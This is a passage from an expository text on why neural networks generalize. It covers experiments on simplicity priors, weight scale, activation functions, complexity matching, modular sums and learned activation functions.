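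The order of learning can still affect the final function if training stops early, or if the slow part of the target is enough to get every training label right. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, so its training may end before the ripple has any influence.

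## What happens when the preference for simplicity is weakened?

Random sampling shows that untrained networks favour simple functions, but it can't show that this preference makes trained networks generalize, because some other property of the networks might be responsible. A direct test has to change the strength of the preference and leave everything else alone. ReLU networks are unsuitable because their prior hardly changes when the random weights come from a different distribution. Mingard, Rees and colleagues ran the test with tanh networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

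### A network with an adjustable preference

The targets were functions of seven yes/no variables, as in the work of Valle Pérez and colleagues, so each target was a list of 128 zeros and ones. The network had ten layers of 40 tanh neurons, enough to compute all $2^{128}$ of these functions. Mingard and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per target, each with new starting weights and a new training set. In each trial, the network trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, chosen at random, until it got all of them right, and was then tested on the other 64.

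They measured complexity by counting Lempel-Ziv pieces from both ends of the list, averaging the two counts and multiplying by 7, the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, 128. A constant list scores 7 by definition. The alternating list has three pieces in each direction, so it scores 21. The most complex list in a random sample of 100 million scored 179. Since 128 bits are enough to write out any list, the measure overstates the complexity of the highest-scoring lists.

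The researchers varied $\sigma_w$, the spread of the starting weights (their standard deviation, apart from a correction for the width of the layer). Tanh is almost a straight line near zero and almost flat further out. Similar inputs lead to similar values in every layer when the weights are small. With large weights, most neurons give nearly −1 or +1, and a small difference between two inputs can flip a neuron from one to the other. Each further layer amplifies the difference, so the output changes erratically as the input changes. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and in theory it begins at $\sigma_w = 1$ for infinitely deep networks. In the ten-layer network, the prior began to change appreciably only at about 1.5, as the researchers told a referee in the published *Peer Review File*.

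Mingard and colleagues also work out the extreme case in the paper's *Supplementary Information*. In an infinitely wide and deep network, as $\sigma_w$ grows without limit, the outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated. Each output is then an independent, fair coin toss, so every function has the same probability, $2^{-128}$. The main experiments compared $\sigma_w = 1$, where the prior is close to that of a ReLU network, with $\sigma_w = 8$, where the preference for simplicity is weaker but still present.

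### Simple targets suffer and complex ones gain nothing

On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ made far more errors than the one with $\sigma_w = 1$. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did poorly. An unbiased learner, which picked at random from all functions that fit, did no better than chance on any target.

With $\sigma_w = 1$, the function learned most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas with $\sigma_w = 8$ the learned functions were typically more complex than the target. The network with $\sigma_w = 8$ did no better than the other on complex targets, although on a crude reading of complexity matching it should have, since it usually produces complex functions.

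The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner has an average error of exactly 50% over all $2^{128}$ targets. A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on some complex ones. The deficit on each can be tiny, because it can be spread over the roughly half of all functions that have the maximum complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a visible deficit using five inputs instead of seven, with parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) as the target. After training on 16 of the 32 input combinations, the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ predicted the rest less accurately than a coin toss would.

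The same network also generalized rather badly on the list 1001 repeated eight times, which is simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure. This function had not appeared in any of 100 million random networks. The upper bound on probability allows simple functions to be this rare. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, the network learned both parity and the longer version of the repeating list, perhaps because only 28 inputs were left to predict.

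Large starting weights could also harm a network in ways unrelated to its prior. ReLU networks can be used to test this, because $\sigma_w$ hardly affects their prior. When Mingard and colleagues trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the networks generalized well at every value of $\sigma_w$. This supports the prior as the explanation for the tanh results, which also came from cross-entropy training. With squared error, however, ReLU networks did worse at large $\sigma_w$ even though their prior hardly changed. Large starting weights can therefore hurt generalization without changing the prior, and a comparison that uses squared error can't separate this effect from the effect of the prior.

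### Why a small change in the prior matters

The prior at $\sigma_w = 8$ is still very uneven. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This isn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. The total probability of a level of complexity is the number of functions on it times the probability of each. If each function has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level gets the same weight. If the preference is half as strong in the exponent, $2^{-K/2}$, the weight of a level grows as $2^{K/2}$:

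| Complexity | Number of functions | Weight of the level with $2^{-K}$ | Weight of the level with $2^{-K/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2^{20}$, about a million | 1 | $2^{10}$, about a thousand |
| 60 | $2^{60}$, about $10^{18}$ | 1 | $2^{30}$, about a billion |
| 100 | $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$ | 1 | $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$ |

In the last column, the total probability of level 100 is $2^{40}$, or about $10^{12}$, times that of level 20. Yet any single function on level 20 is $2^{40}$ times as probable as any single function on level 100. A learner can therefore strongly prefer any individual simple function to any individual complex one and still almost always produce complex functions.

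In the measured priors, the probability of each complexity level was nearly the same with $\sigma_w = 1$, but rose steeply with complexity when $\sigma_w = 8$. The contrast remained when the researchers measured complexity by the balance of zeros and ones in the list, or by the length of the shortest logical formula of a standard form. In their abstract, Mingard and colleagues write that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. The preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), uses the more cautious phrase "strong enough to counteract", which better fits a nearly flat curve on an approximate scale.

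An idealized calculation shows how the data determine which functions are favored under the flat prior. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 127, and each wrong function agrees with each training label with probability 1/2. After 64 examples, a fraction $2^{-64}$ of the wrong functions at every complexity level still fit the data.

- With the flat prior, the surviving wrong functions have a combined weight of $128 \times 2^{-64} = 2^{-57}$. A target of complexity 20 has weight $2^{-20}$, so it is favoured by $2^{37}$ to 1, or about 100 billion to 1.
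- With $2^{-K/2}$, the surviving wrong functions have a combined weight of about 2.4, nearly all of it on the most complex levels. The same target has weight $2^{-10}$, so the odds are about 2,500 to 1 against it.

The calculation also shows why a weaker preference for simplicity doesn't help with complex targets. If the target has complexity 100, the flat prior gives it a weight of only $2^{-100}$, and the wrong functions that fit the labels outweigh it by $2^{43}$ to 1. With $2^{-K/2}$ the ratio is even larger. Even if a learner is perfectly matched to the target's complexity and spreads all its probability evenly over level 100, the target still has weight $2^{-100}$, while the wrong functions that fit have a total weight of $2^{-64}$. This is because the level contains $2^{100}$ functions, and 64 yes/no labels aren't enough to identify one of them.

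To learn such a target from so few examples, a network would have to favour a particular family of complex functions, not just a level of complexity. A higher preferred complexity does help with modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, but modular arithmetic is far more regular than a typical function at level 100.

The weaker preference had one small theoretical advantage. Mingard and colleagues used extrapolated priors to calculate an upper bound on each network's error. On the more complex targets, the bound was lower for $\sigma_w = 8$, whose prior gives such functions more probability, but the trained networks still performed poorly on them.

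### A learner with a maximum complexity

Mingard and colleagues also tested the role of complex functions by setting a maximum complexity, $K_M$, and discarding every function above it. This experiment used 100 training examples, so only $2^{28}$ functions (about 268 million) could fit them, which was few enough to check each one for the unbiased learner. They trained 5,000 neural networks and discarded those whose functions exceeded $K_M$.

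When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data at all. Error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error rose roughly in a straight line, as a classical guarantee predicts. If $|H|$ is the number of allowed functions and $m$ the number of examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most

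$$\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Since $|H|$ is about $2^{K_M}$, each extra unit of complexity adds $\ln 2 / 100$ to the limit, or 0.7 percentage points. The network with $\sigma_w = 1$ hardly changed as the cap rose, because it rarely produced the newly allowed functions. In 10,000 samples for one simple target, every function it learned had a complexity of about 70 or less. The functions learned by the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ all had a complexity of about 70 or more, so a low cap would have rejected them all.

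A cap on complexity works best when it matches the target's complexity. The cap only sets a maximum and doesn't favor functions at that level, so its effect differs from complexity matching. The network with a strong preference for simplicity got nearly the same benefit without a cap.

The capped learner's guarantee depends only on how many functions the cap allows, so a small set of very complex functions would get the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with good generalization. They think people who appeal to simplicity rely on an unstated assumption about the world that they haven't argued for.

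Mingard and colleagues concede the mathematical point and give their own example. Knowing that exactly 32 of the 128 outputs are 1 cuts the number of candidate functions by a factor of more than 100 million. The guarantee then improves for all the remaining functions, both the simple ones and those that look random. They defend a limit on complexity as a natural way to narrow the choice, because each bit below the maximum halves the number of candidates. This works only if real targets lie below the limit. *Solomonoff induction* likewise concludes that such a prior has no justification in itself, so researchers should work out what it assumes. The experiments show that a preference for simplicity helps when the target is simple, but they can't show that the targets people care about are simple.

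### Predicting what trained networks learn

If the prior causes the result, it should predict which functions training produces. Mingard and colleagues tested this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a function by its likelihood, here the probability that it fits the training data. As in guess and check, a function with error $\epsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, this is about 60% for a function with one wrong output out of 128 and 0.1% for one with 13 wrong.

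There are too many functions to do this one at a time, so they worked by level of complexity:

$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K) \times \big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the five most accurate functions found at complexity $K$. This likelihood peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak sharpens as examples accumulate. The target affects only this likelihood, and the network affects only the prior $P(K)$.

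They compared the product with the complexities of functions that 1,000 trained networks had learned, for several targets and training set sizes. They measured differences with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between the product and the trained networks' distribution averaged 0.27 for one value of $\sigma_w$ and 0.28 for the other, compared with 2.26 between the networks trained with $\sigma_w = 1$ and those trained with $\sigma_w = 8$. The same likelihood curves, combined with two different priors, therefore account for most of the difference between the networks.

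The prediction is not exact. Mingard and colleagues found that the predicted and actual averages differed significantly in all but two cases. The formula also treats all the functions at a level as if they fitted as well as the best five, a choice they had no prior justification for. Using the best one or the best fifty instead made little difference.

### Larger inputs and real images

Seven inputs are very few, and one anonymous referee in the *Peer Review File* called the setting "extremely unrealistic" and opposed publication through two rounds. The researchers replied that physicists learned much about magnetism from the Ising model, which leaves out most of the detail of real magnets. They argued that the whole problem of why networks don't overfit already arises when a network must choose among $2^{64}$ fitting functions.

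Another experiment used 128 yes/no inputs and up to 16,384 training examples. Networks with $\sigma_w$ of 1 or 2 learned the easiest target, which copies the first input. Networks with larger $\sigma_w$ began to learn it only with enough data. No network learned the parity of all 128 inputs or a random function.

Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks classified every training image correctly. Test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. Random networks computed much more complex functions with $\sigma_w = 2$ than with $\sigma_w = 1$, as measured by how easily small changes to an image altered its label.

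They then made the MNIST target more complex by giving random labels to 25% or 50% of the training images. The advantage of the stronger preference shrank, as it had on complex Boolean targets. This is weaker evidence than the Boolean results, partly because the image networks were too large for the researchers to calculate the likelihoods and repeat the test of prior times likelihood. The researchers also partly assumed that the original image tasks are simple, though Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images vary in only about 15 effective dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images in about 35 out of 3,072.

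### Fine-tuning and stronger preferences

Mingard and colleagues ask why networks with enough capacity to memorize their data generalize at all. They treat this as separate from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well, for example with a better architecture or training method, and they do not address that second question. Their result is therefore compatible with Teney and colleagues' finding that activation functions tailored to a dataset can beat ReLU by producing more complex solutions. Raising $\sigma_w$ to 8 makes almost all kinds of complex functions more likely, whereas a tailored activation function may favour the useful ones.

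They also couldn't make the preference for simplicity much stronger. Lowering $\sigma_w$ below 1 barely changed the prior or the test error. In the limit of very small weights, tanh becomes linear and the preference weakens slightly again. The experiments therefore cover only the side of the flat prior where the preference is weaker. If the preference were stronger, the researchers expect the opposite failure, in which a network can hardly find complex functions even when they are needed to fit the data.

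There is some recent evidence of that failure. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared fully connected networks with transformers, which Paren takes to have the stronger simplicity preference. Both had to learn the parity of a hidden half of the inputs, sometimes with wrong labels mixed in. The task became harder as the number of inputs grew. Transformers coped better with wrong labels but struggled with the harder parities even with plenty of data, while fully connected networks improved steadily on those parities as data increased.

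The comparison changes much more than the strength of the simplicity preference. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate and extra measures against overfitting. With a fixed number of training steps, they sometimes did worse when given more distinct examples, because they had not yet fitted the training set when training stopped. So at least part of their poor performance came from slow optimization, rather than from fitting the training set with the wrong function.

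## Can a network be built to prefer complex functions?

Mingard and colleagues' tanh network usually computed complex functions when its starting weights were large, but it learned complex targets no better than with smaller ones. Complexity matching needs a stronger example, an architecture that prefers complex functions and also outperforms ReLU on a complex task. Teney and colleagues looked for one by measuring the preferred complexity of many architectures with random weights, then training some of them on tasks of increasing frequency.

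### Turning a random network into a picture

Teney and colleagues measured networks that take two numbers between −1 and 1 and return one number. They drew the weights at random and evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs. The 4,096 outputs form a greyscale picture of the function. A simple function looks like a soft gradient, and a very complex one looks like television static.

They drew each weight $W$ uniformly between $-s$ and $s$, where

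$$s = \alpha \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. A common default for starting weights is $\alpha = 1$, and a larger $\alpha$ gives larger weights. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, $s$ is 0.22 at the default and 0.87 with $\alpha = 4$. The additional weights $b$ always came from the range −1 to 1. Other distributions, including Gaussian and long-tailed ones, gave similar results.

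They scored each picture in three ways:

- Fourier complexity now covers waves in two directions, with up to 32 cycles in each.
- Polynomial complexity replaces the waves with a fixed series of polynomials and takes their average order. A picture that brightens steadily from left to right needs only orders 0 and 1, so it scores low.
- For Lempel-Ziv complexity, they rounded the outputs to ten levels, read the picture column by column, and counted the entries in the dictionary that the compression algorithm builds.

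The polynomial scores closely followed the other two. Teney and colleagues also checked the frequencies of each random network and found that they formed a single peak, so the average frequency did not come from a mixture of very slow and very fast waves. Nearly all the scores for ordinary ReLU networks were low, and they varied little between random draws.

### What each component does

ReLU keeps complexity low because doubling its input also doubles its output (or leaves it at zero). Doubling all the weights in a layer, including $b$, therefore strengthens the picture's contrast but leaves its pattern unchanged. Contrast does not affect the complexity scores. In the Fourier formula, for example, the doubling appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

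The complexity of a network with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations rises sharply with the size of its weights, so the network has no preferred complexity until someone fixes that size. Doubling the input to a sine doubles the number of cycles, while doubling the input to tanh makes its step steeper and doubling the input to a Gaussian makes its bell-shaped bump narrower. GELU and other smooth relatives of ReLU are only slightly sensitive to weight size. A sine network can still be biased toward low frequencies if its weights are small. In the function-fitting tests in *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance* (2026), sine did worse than ReLU without rescaling, but with suitable scaling it showed little bias toward low frequencies.

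This sensitivity also matters during training. Teney and colleagues found that average weight size changed little as networks trained, but a growing minority of weights became very large.

Depth raises complexity by applying the non-linear function again and again. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out why its effect depends so much on the activation function. They studied extremely wide random networks, with weights scaled so that values keep the same typical size in every layer. Let $u$ be the similarity of two inputs, where 1 means identical, and let $\kappa(u)$ be the similarity of the results after one layer. For nearly identical inputs,

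$$1 - \kappa(u) \approx \kappa'(1)\,(1 - u)$$

Each layer multiplies a small difference by the slope $\kappa'(1)$, so $L$ layers multiply it by about $\kappa'(1)^L$ while it remains small. If the slope is below 1, differences die out and a deep network's output is almost constant. If it is above 1, differences grow exponentially, as in the chaotic regime. The slope is exactly 1 for ReLU and above 1 for tanh. (The scaling here rules out the small weights with which Mingard and colleagues kept tanh simple.)

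The table gives the highest frequency needed to account for 99% of the variance of such a random function, as Di Lillo and colleagues estimated it by simulation:

| Depth | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 40 | 3 | 135 |
| 60 | 2 | 547 |
| 80 | 1 | more than 1,537 |

The remaining 1% also matters for ReLU. Deep ReLU networks compute functions that are smooth except for rare, sharp spikes. Di Lillo and colleagues connect these spikes with the networks' ability to represent complicated functions after training.

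With a Gaussian bump as the activation, depth can make the function simpler or more complex, depending on the bump's width. At the standard width the slope is 1/3, so depth makes the function simpler. Multiplying the bump's input by a factor $\alpha$ changes the slope to $\alpha^4/(1 + 2\alpha^2)$. This exceeds 1 once $\alpha$ is above about 1.55, and depth then makes the function more complex. Cosine has a similar threshold at about 1.1. Too much depth can be harmful in practice. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) describes how deeper sine networks add high-frequency waves that the target doesn't contain, and so predict badly between the training points.

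Width had no effect on complexity. Teney and colleagues explain that the contributions of the neurons in a layer average out, however many there are. Peleg and Hein (2024) found independent supporting evidence in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, where guess-and-check experiments showed that extra width didn't change the probability that a random ReLU network fits the training set.

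Extra depth lowered both this probability and accuracy on new data, and Peleg and Hein concluded that deeper ReLU networks produce more complex functions. This seems to contradict the finding that ReLU networks stay simple at any depth, but the deeper networks may instead have failed because their functions were too simple. Calculations by Di Lillo and colleagues show that deep random ReLU networks are nearly constant, and a network that gives almost every input the same label will rarely fit a training set with two classes.

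Three other components change complexity:

- Layer normalization shifts and rescales the values in a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the activation function. If all the weights triple, so does the standard deviation, and the division cancels the change. Complexity then no longer depends on weight size, whatever the activation function. Most designs follow this step with a learned scaling factor, which can act as a single dial for complexity.
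- Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, giving $x + \phi(x)$. The signal can then bypass the stack of non-linear functions. In the random networks, this pushed complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function and every depth.
- Multiplicative interactions multiply two sets of values inside the network. Multiplying waves creates faster ones: $\sin 3x \cdot \sin 4x$ equals $\frac{1}{2}\cos x - \frac{1}{2}\cos 7x$, so waves of 3 and 4 cycles produce one of 7. These interactions raised complexity even in ReLU networks.

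Transformers combine some components that raise complexity with others that lower it. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights mostly respond to the same changes.

### A network with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues also designed a network without any bias toward particular frequencies. It has one hidden layer of sine neurons, each with a fixed frequency, which together cover all the frequencies that the grid can represent. Training can adjust only each wave's strength and phase (how far it is shifted sideways). With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong on average.

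Treating all frequencies alike produces complex functions, because most available frequencies are not low. A list of eight outputs with four equally strong waves has a Fourier complexity of $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5$, compared with 1.59 for the list 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1. On the two-dimensional grid, the random functions look like white noise.

The researchers trained this network on 40% of the pixels in a small photograph of a cameraman. It reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random. Since the network can draw almost any picture on the grid, the known pixels barely constrain the others. A ReLU network trained on the same pixels filled the gaps with smooth areas and lost some fine detail. Teney and colleagues also repeated the experiment by Chiang and colleagues with the unbiased network in place of the ordinary one, and guess and check stopped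 working. It still worked when they changed the loss function instead.

The unbiased network's failure fits the earlier evidence that generalization requires a bias, but it doesn't show that a bias toward complexity ever helps.

### Sums that wrap around

Teney and colleagues used a classification task whose target frequency can be adjusted. Each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the network must decide whether their sum modulo $M$ falls in the lower part of the range of possible remainders. With $M = 10$, a sum of 21 leaves a remainder of 1 and belongs to one class, while a sum of 28 leaves 8 and belongs to the other. As the sum increases, the correct class switches twice every $M$ steps, so a smaller $M$ gives a higher frequency. Over a range of 140, it switches 28 times for $M = 10$, 40 times for $M = 7$ and 70 times for $M = 4$.

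The networks had four layers of width 128. The researchers trained each design five times for 3,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. To adjust preferred complexity, they put a constant factor $\alpha$ inside every activation function:

$$x \leftarrow \phi\big(\alpha (Wx + b)\big)$$

A random network with this factor computes the same kind of function as one with weights $\alpha$ times as large, but the two would train differently. Large weights need many small steps to change much relative to their size. With the factor, the stored weights keep their normal size, so training can change them as easily as before.

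The ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly for all three versions but generalized only for $M = 10$. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations generalized on all three with a suitable $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ rose with the frequency of the target. When Teney and colleagues fitted a curve to the accuracy of the Gaussian networks, its peak moved to a larger $\alpha$ with each step from $M = 10$ to $M = 4$, and accuracy fell again beyond the peak.

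Complexity matching predicts this rise and fall. *What Can One Expect When Solving PDEs Using Shallow Neural Networks?* (2025) also reports that accuracy on differential equations first improved and then worsened as the scaling inside the activation function increased. The network couldn't represent the rapidly varying parts of the solution with too little scaling, and with too much, its randomly chosen frequencies were too far apart to cover the ones it needed.

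The gain is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' results, because modular sums are far more regular than most complex functions. Stretching a smooth bump or wave makes regular, rapid variation more likely, which modular sums require.

The experiment doesn't rule out the ladder account, however. Teney and colleagues report no runs with larger training sets, which might have let the ReLU network learn the faster sums too.

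### Does a complex start lead to a complex solution?

Networks that compute complex functions before training also tend to compute complex functions afterwards. Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, argued that the starting function causes the final one. They trained a ReLU network on a high-frequency wave, then on points from a wave with a tenth of the frequency. The network fitted the new points but kept the high-frequency wave, so its predictions between those points were poor. They also trained nine image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels before switching to the correct ones. All nine reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy was between 6 and 37 percentage points lower than after an ordinary initialization.

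Teney and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which the architecture's bias shapes both the random function and the trained one. To test it, they gave ReLU and tanh networks a complex starting point by training them on fast two-dimensional waves, then trained them on slower waves running in another direction. The ReLU networks kept the fast waves at first but lost them with enough training, while the tanh networks kept them for longer. In the ReLU networks, the architecture's bias toward simplicity eventually outweighed the complex starting point.

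They also tested where networks store complexity by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. After shuffling, ReLU networks returned to simple functions, while networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations kept some of their complexity. A complex function in a ReLU network therefore depends on a precise arrangement of weights, which further training easily disturbs. In the other networks, complexity depends partly on the weights being large.

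Teney and colleagues call the results of the retraining test preliminary and give no accuracy figures. They believe Ramasinghe and colleagues stopped training too early. This may not fully explain the result, since a network that already fits the new points exactly has no error left to correct, so further gradient descent won't remove the fast wave.

The choice of optimizer could also explain the disagreement. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although training accuracy was always above 99.5%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed the gap. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 points,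 and it vanished with well-tuned stochastic gradient descent that used a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights. Ramasinghe and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, whereas Teney and colleagues used Adam for their picture networks.

The classifiers that Das and colleagues trained also normalize values inside the network, so the size of the starting weights probably affected training more than it affected the starting function. Their results show that a starting point can have a lasting effect, but not whether a complex starting function does. On present evidence, the architecture's bias can overcome a complex starting function, though not under every training method.

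### What a single number leaves out

Some activation functions failed on the modular sums at every value of $\alpha$, even though changing $\alpha$ could raise or lower their complexity. Random networks with different activation functions also produce visibly different patterns at the same level of complexity. Teney and colleagues conclude that none of their measures fully captures an inductive bias. Their 2026 transformer study supports this conclusion, since activation functions tuned to one algorithmic task rarely helped on others.

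The researchers had to find the best $\alpha$ by trying different values, because the function $g$, which relates complexity before and after training, is unknown. The results on modular sums therefore confirm the direction of the predicted shift but not the formula for matching.

The measurements also come from small networks. A grid with 64 values per input has 4,096 points for two inputs but about $10^{18}$ for ten, so the full Fourier analysis is impractical for realistic data. Teney and colleagues relied on simulations and left a mathematical treatment to others. Di Lillo and colleagues have published one for very wide networks.

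One attempt to extend the findings failed. EleutherAI, an AI research group, measured local volume, which is roughly how much of the weight space around a network computes nearly the same function. If complex functions fill less of that space, larger weights and extra layers should reduce the volume, but EleutherAI found no such reduction in random networks. When it trained networks on modular addition, the ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks showed grokking. Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. The group doubted that any single measure of complexity could capture a network's inductive bias.

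This test used local volume, which does not measure how a function varies across its inputs, so it did not repeat the original measurements. The failure may have more to do with the method than with the idea being tested. EleutherAI later found that local volume also did poorly at detecting misaligned models and unusual data, and stopped pursuing it. If the method is sound, the result is at least as much of a problem for the simplicity preference account, which makes the same assumption about the space of weights.

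Teney and colleagues present their findings as correcting the common belief that neural networks are inherently biased toward simplicity. Bushnaq replied that common wisdom never ruled out badly biased architectures. The reply is fair for the network without a preferred frequency, which nobody would use to make predictions, but less convincing for the Gaussian and sine networks, because their bias was better than ReLU's on the faster modular sums. A defender of the ladder account therefore can't call an architecture good or bad without considering the target.

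## Which preference suits images and which suits tables?

In the modular-sum experiments, researchers could set the target's frequency. With real data, nobody knows the target's complexity in advance, and the best activation function may not be ReLU, tanh or any of the other familiar ones. Teney and colleagues therefore used optimization in their 2025 study to find a new activation function for each dataset. If the result resembles ReLU, ReLU probably suits the task. If it looks different and works better, researchers can compare the trained networks to see whether the better ones compute more complex functions.

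### Learning an activation function

The method describes the activation function as a curve through about 50 points, evenly spaced between −5 and 5. Straight lines join neighbouring points, and the curve is flat beyond the two ends. Only the heights of the points are adjustable, but that is enough to make the curve smooth, jagged or wavy. The heights start either at zero or in the shape of ReLU. The search then runs as follows:

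1. Draw new random weights for the network, and split the training data into one part for training and another for validation.
2. In the inner loop, train the weights on the first part while the curve stays fixed.
3. In the outer loop, measure the loss on the validation part and move the heights a little in the direction that reduces it.
4. Return to the first step, with a slightly longer inner loop each time, until the validation results get worse.
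5. Freeze the curve and use it like any other activation function, in a fresh training run with new random weights.

Most earlier methods adjusted the curve and the weights together to fit only the training data. The resulting curve may work at the end of training but not at the beginning. Here the curve has to work from many random starting points, and the outer loop optimizes it for predictions on data that the weights were not trained on.

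The search easily gets stuck, so Teney and colleagues ran it several times with different settings and kept the curve with the best validation accuracy. Choosing the best curve explains little of the improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, they got 53.1% accuracy with ReLU, 56.6% with the average learned curve and 57.2% with the best one.

### Total variation between training examples

To calculate total variation, the researchers evaluate a trained network at 100 evenly spaced points on each line between two training examples with different labels. Before adding up the steps, they subtract a straight line that joins the outputs at the two ends. If $r_i$ is what remains at point $i$, the total variation is

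$$\text{TV} = \text{average over 200 lines of } \sum_{i=1}^{99} |r_{i+1} - r_i|$$

Suppose there were only five points, with outputs 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The straight line between the ends gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and subtracting it from the outputs leaves remainders of 0, 0.25, −0.3, 0.05 and 0. The absolute differences between consecutive remainders add up to 1.2. This sum is zero for any network whose output is linear.

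On networks trained on one table of data, total variation scores agreed closely with Fourier complexity. But total variation doubles when a network's output doubles, unlike Fourier complexity. Its scores also aren't comparable across datasets, because the distances between examples differ.

### Images with labels as classes

Teney and colleagues trained fully connected networks, with one to four hidden layers and residual connections, on four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In ordinary classification, learned activation functions barely beat ReLU. The plots in the published paper and its appendix show test accuracies of roughly 94% to 97% on MNIST and 47% to 50% on CIFAR-10, whatever the activation function.

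The search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU. Researchers had already arrived at GELU by trial and error, largely on image tasks, so they seem to have found a curve that small changes can't improve much. This fits with the results of Mingard and colleagues, who found that a weaker preference for simplicity hurt accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The search from zero, however, found a quite different function, a short ripple that dies away on both sides, and it worked as well as ReLU. Accuracy also had no clear correlation with complexity among the classification networks. The experiment therefore shows that a new activation function offers little benefit on these tasks, but it does not show that ReLU succeeds on them because its functions are simple.

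An accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10 is also poor. The Inception network in the random-label experiments did far better, probably in large part because it is convolutional. An activation function can't give a network the preferences that come from convolution.

### The same images with labels as numbers

The researchers then changed only the form of the answer, replacing the network's ten outputs, one per class, with a single output that had to predict the class number. They counted a prediction as correct if it was closest to the right class number.

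Using the class number as the target makes the target less smooth. In Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts are class 0 and shirts are class 6, with trousers, dresses and sandals among the classes in between. Two garments that look almost the same can therefore need very different outputs. A network with ten outputs, one per class, only has to make one output slightly larger than another to tell them apart.

The appendix gives these accuracies, in percent, for networks with four hidden layers:

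| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on one of the other three | 57.6–64.3 | 73.0–74.5 | 39.7–41.0 | 18.2–23.7 |
| Learned on all four together | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

A curve learned on the same dataset beat ReLU every time, by 1.2 to 11.2 percentage points. These curves were more irregular than those learned for classification. Accuracy now rose with total variation, and the networks with learned curves computed more complex functions than the ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues concluded that ReLU's preference for simplicity partly explains why predicting numbers is difficult.

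If so, it makes little sense to say that simplicity suits images. Both experiments used the same photographs and labels, and changing how the network outputs its answer was enough to make a different activation function preferable.

### Did complexity cause the gains?

Teney and colleagues point out that the SVHN results cast doubt on whether total variation fully explains accuracy. Networks with ReLU and networks with learned curves had different accuracies at the same total variation. The search can change anything about the curve that improves validation results, so it can find useful properties that total variation doesn't measure.

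The results for borrowed curves strengthen this doubt. Teney and colleagues describe them as positive transfer, but only four of the twelve combinations beat ReLU, and three of those were on CIFAR-10, where ReLU did little better than guessing. All three borrowed curves did worse than ReLU on SVHN, where the dataset's own curve gained most. If SVHN only needed more complexity, we might expect at least one curve learned for another irregular target to help. Each may have overshot or undershot the right level, but the appendix doesn't give their complexities.

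The correlation between accuracy and complexity may also arise because the plots include networks at different stages of training. An untrained network has low accuracy, and if it gives nearly the same number for every image, it also has low total variation. As it learns to spread its outputs over ten class numbers, both rise. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if complexity had no effect on generalization.

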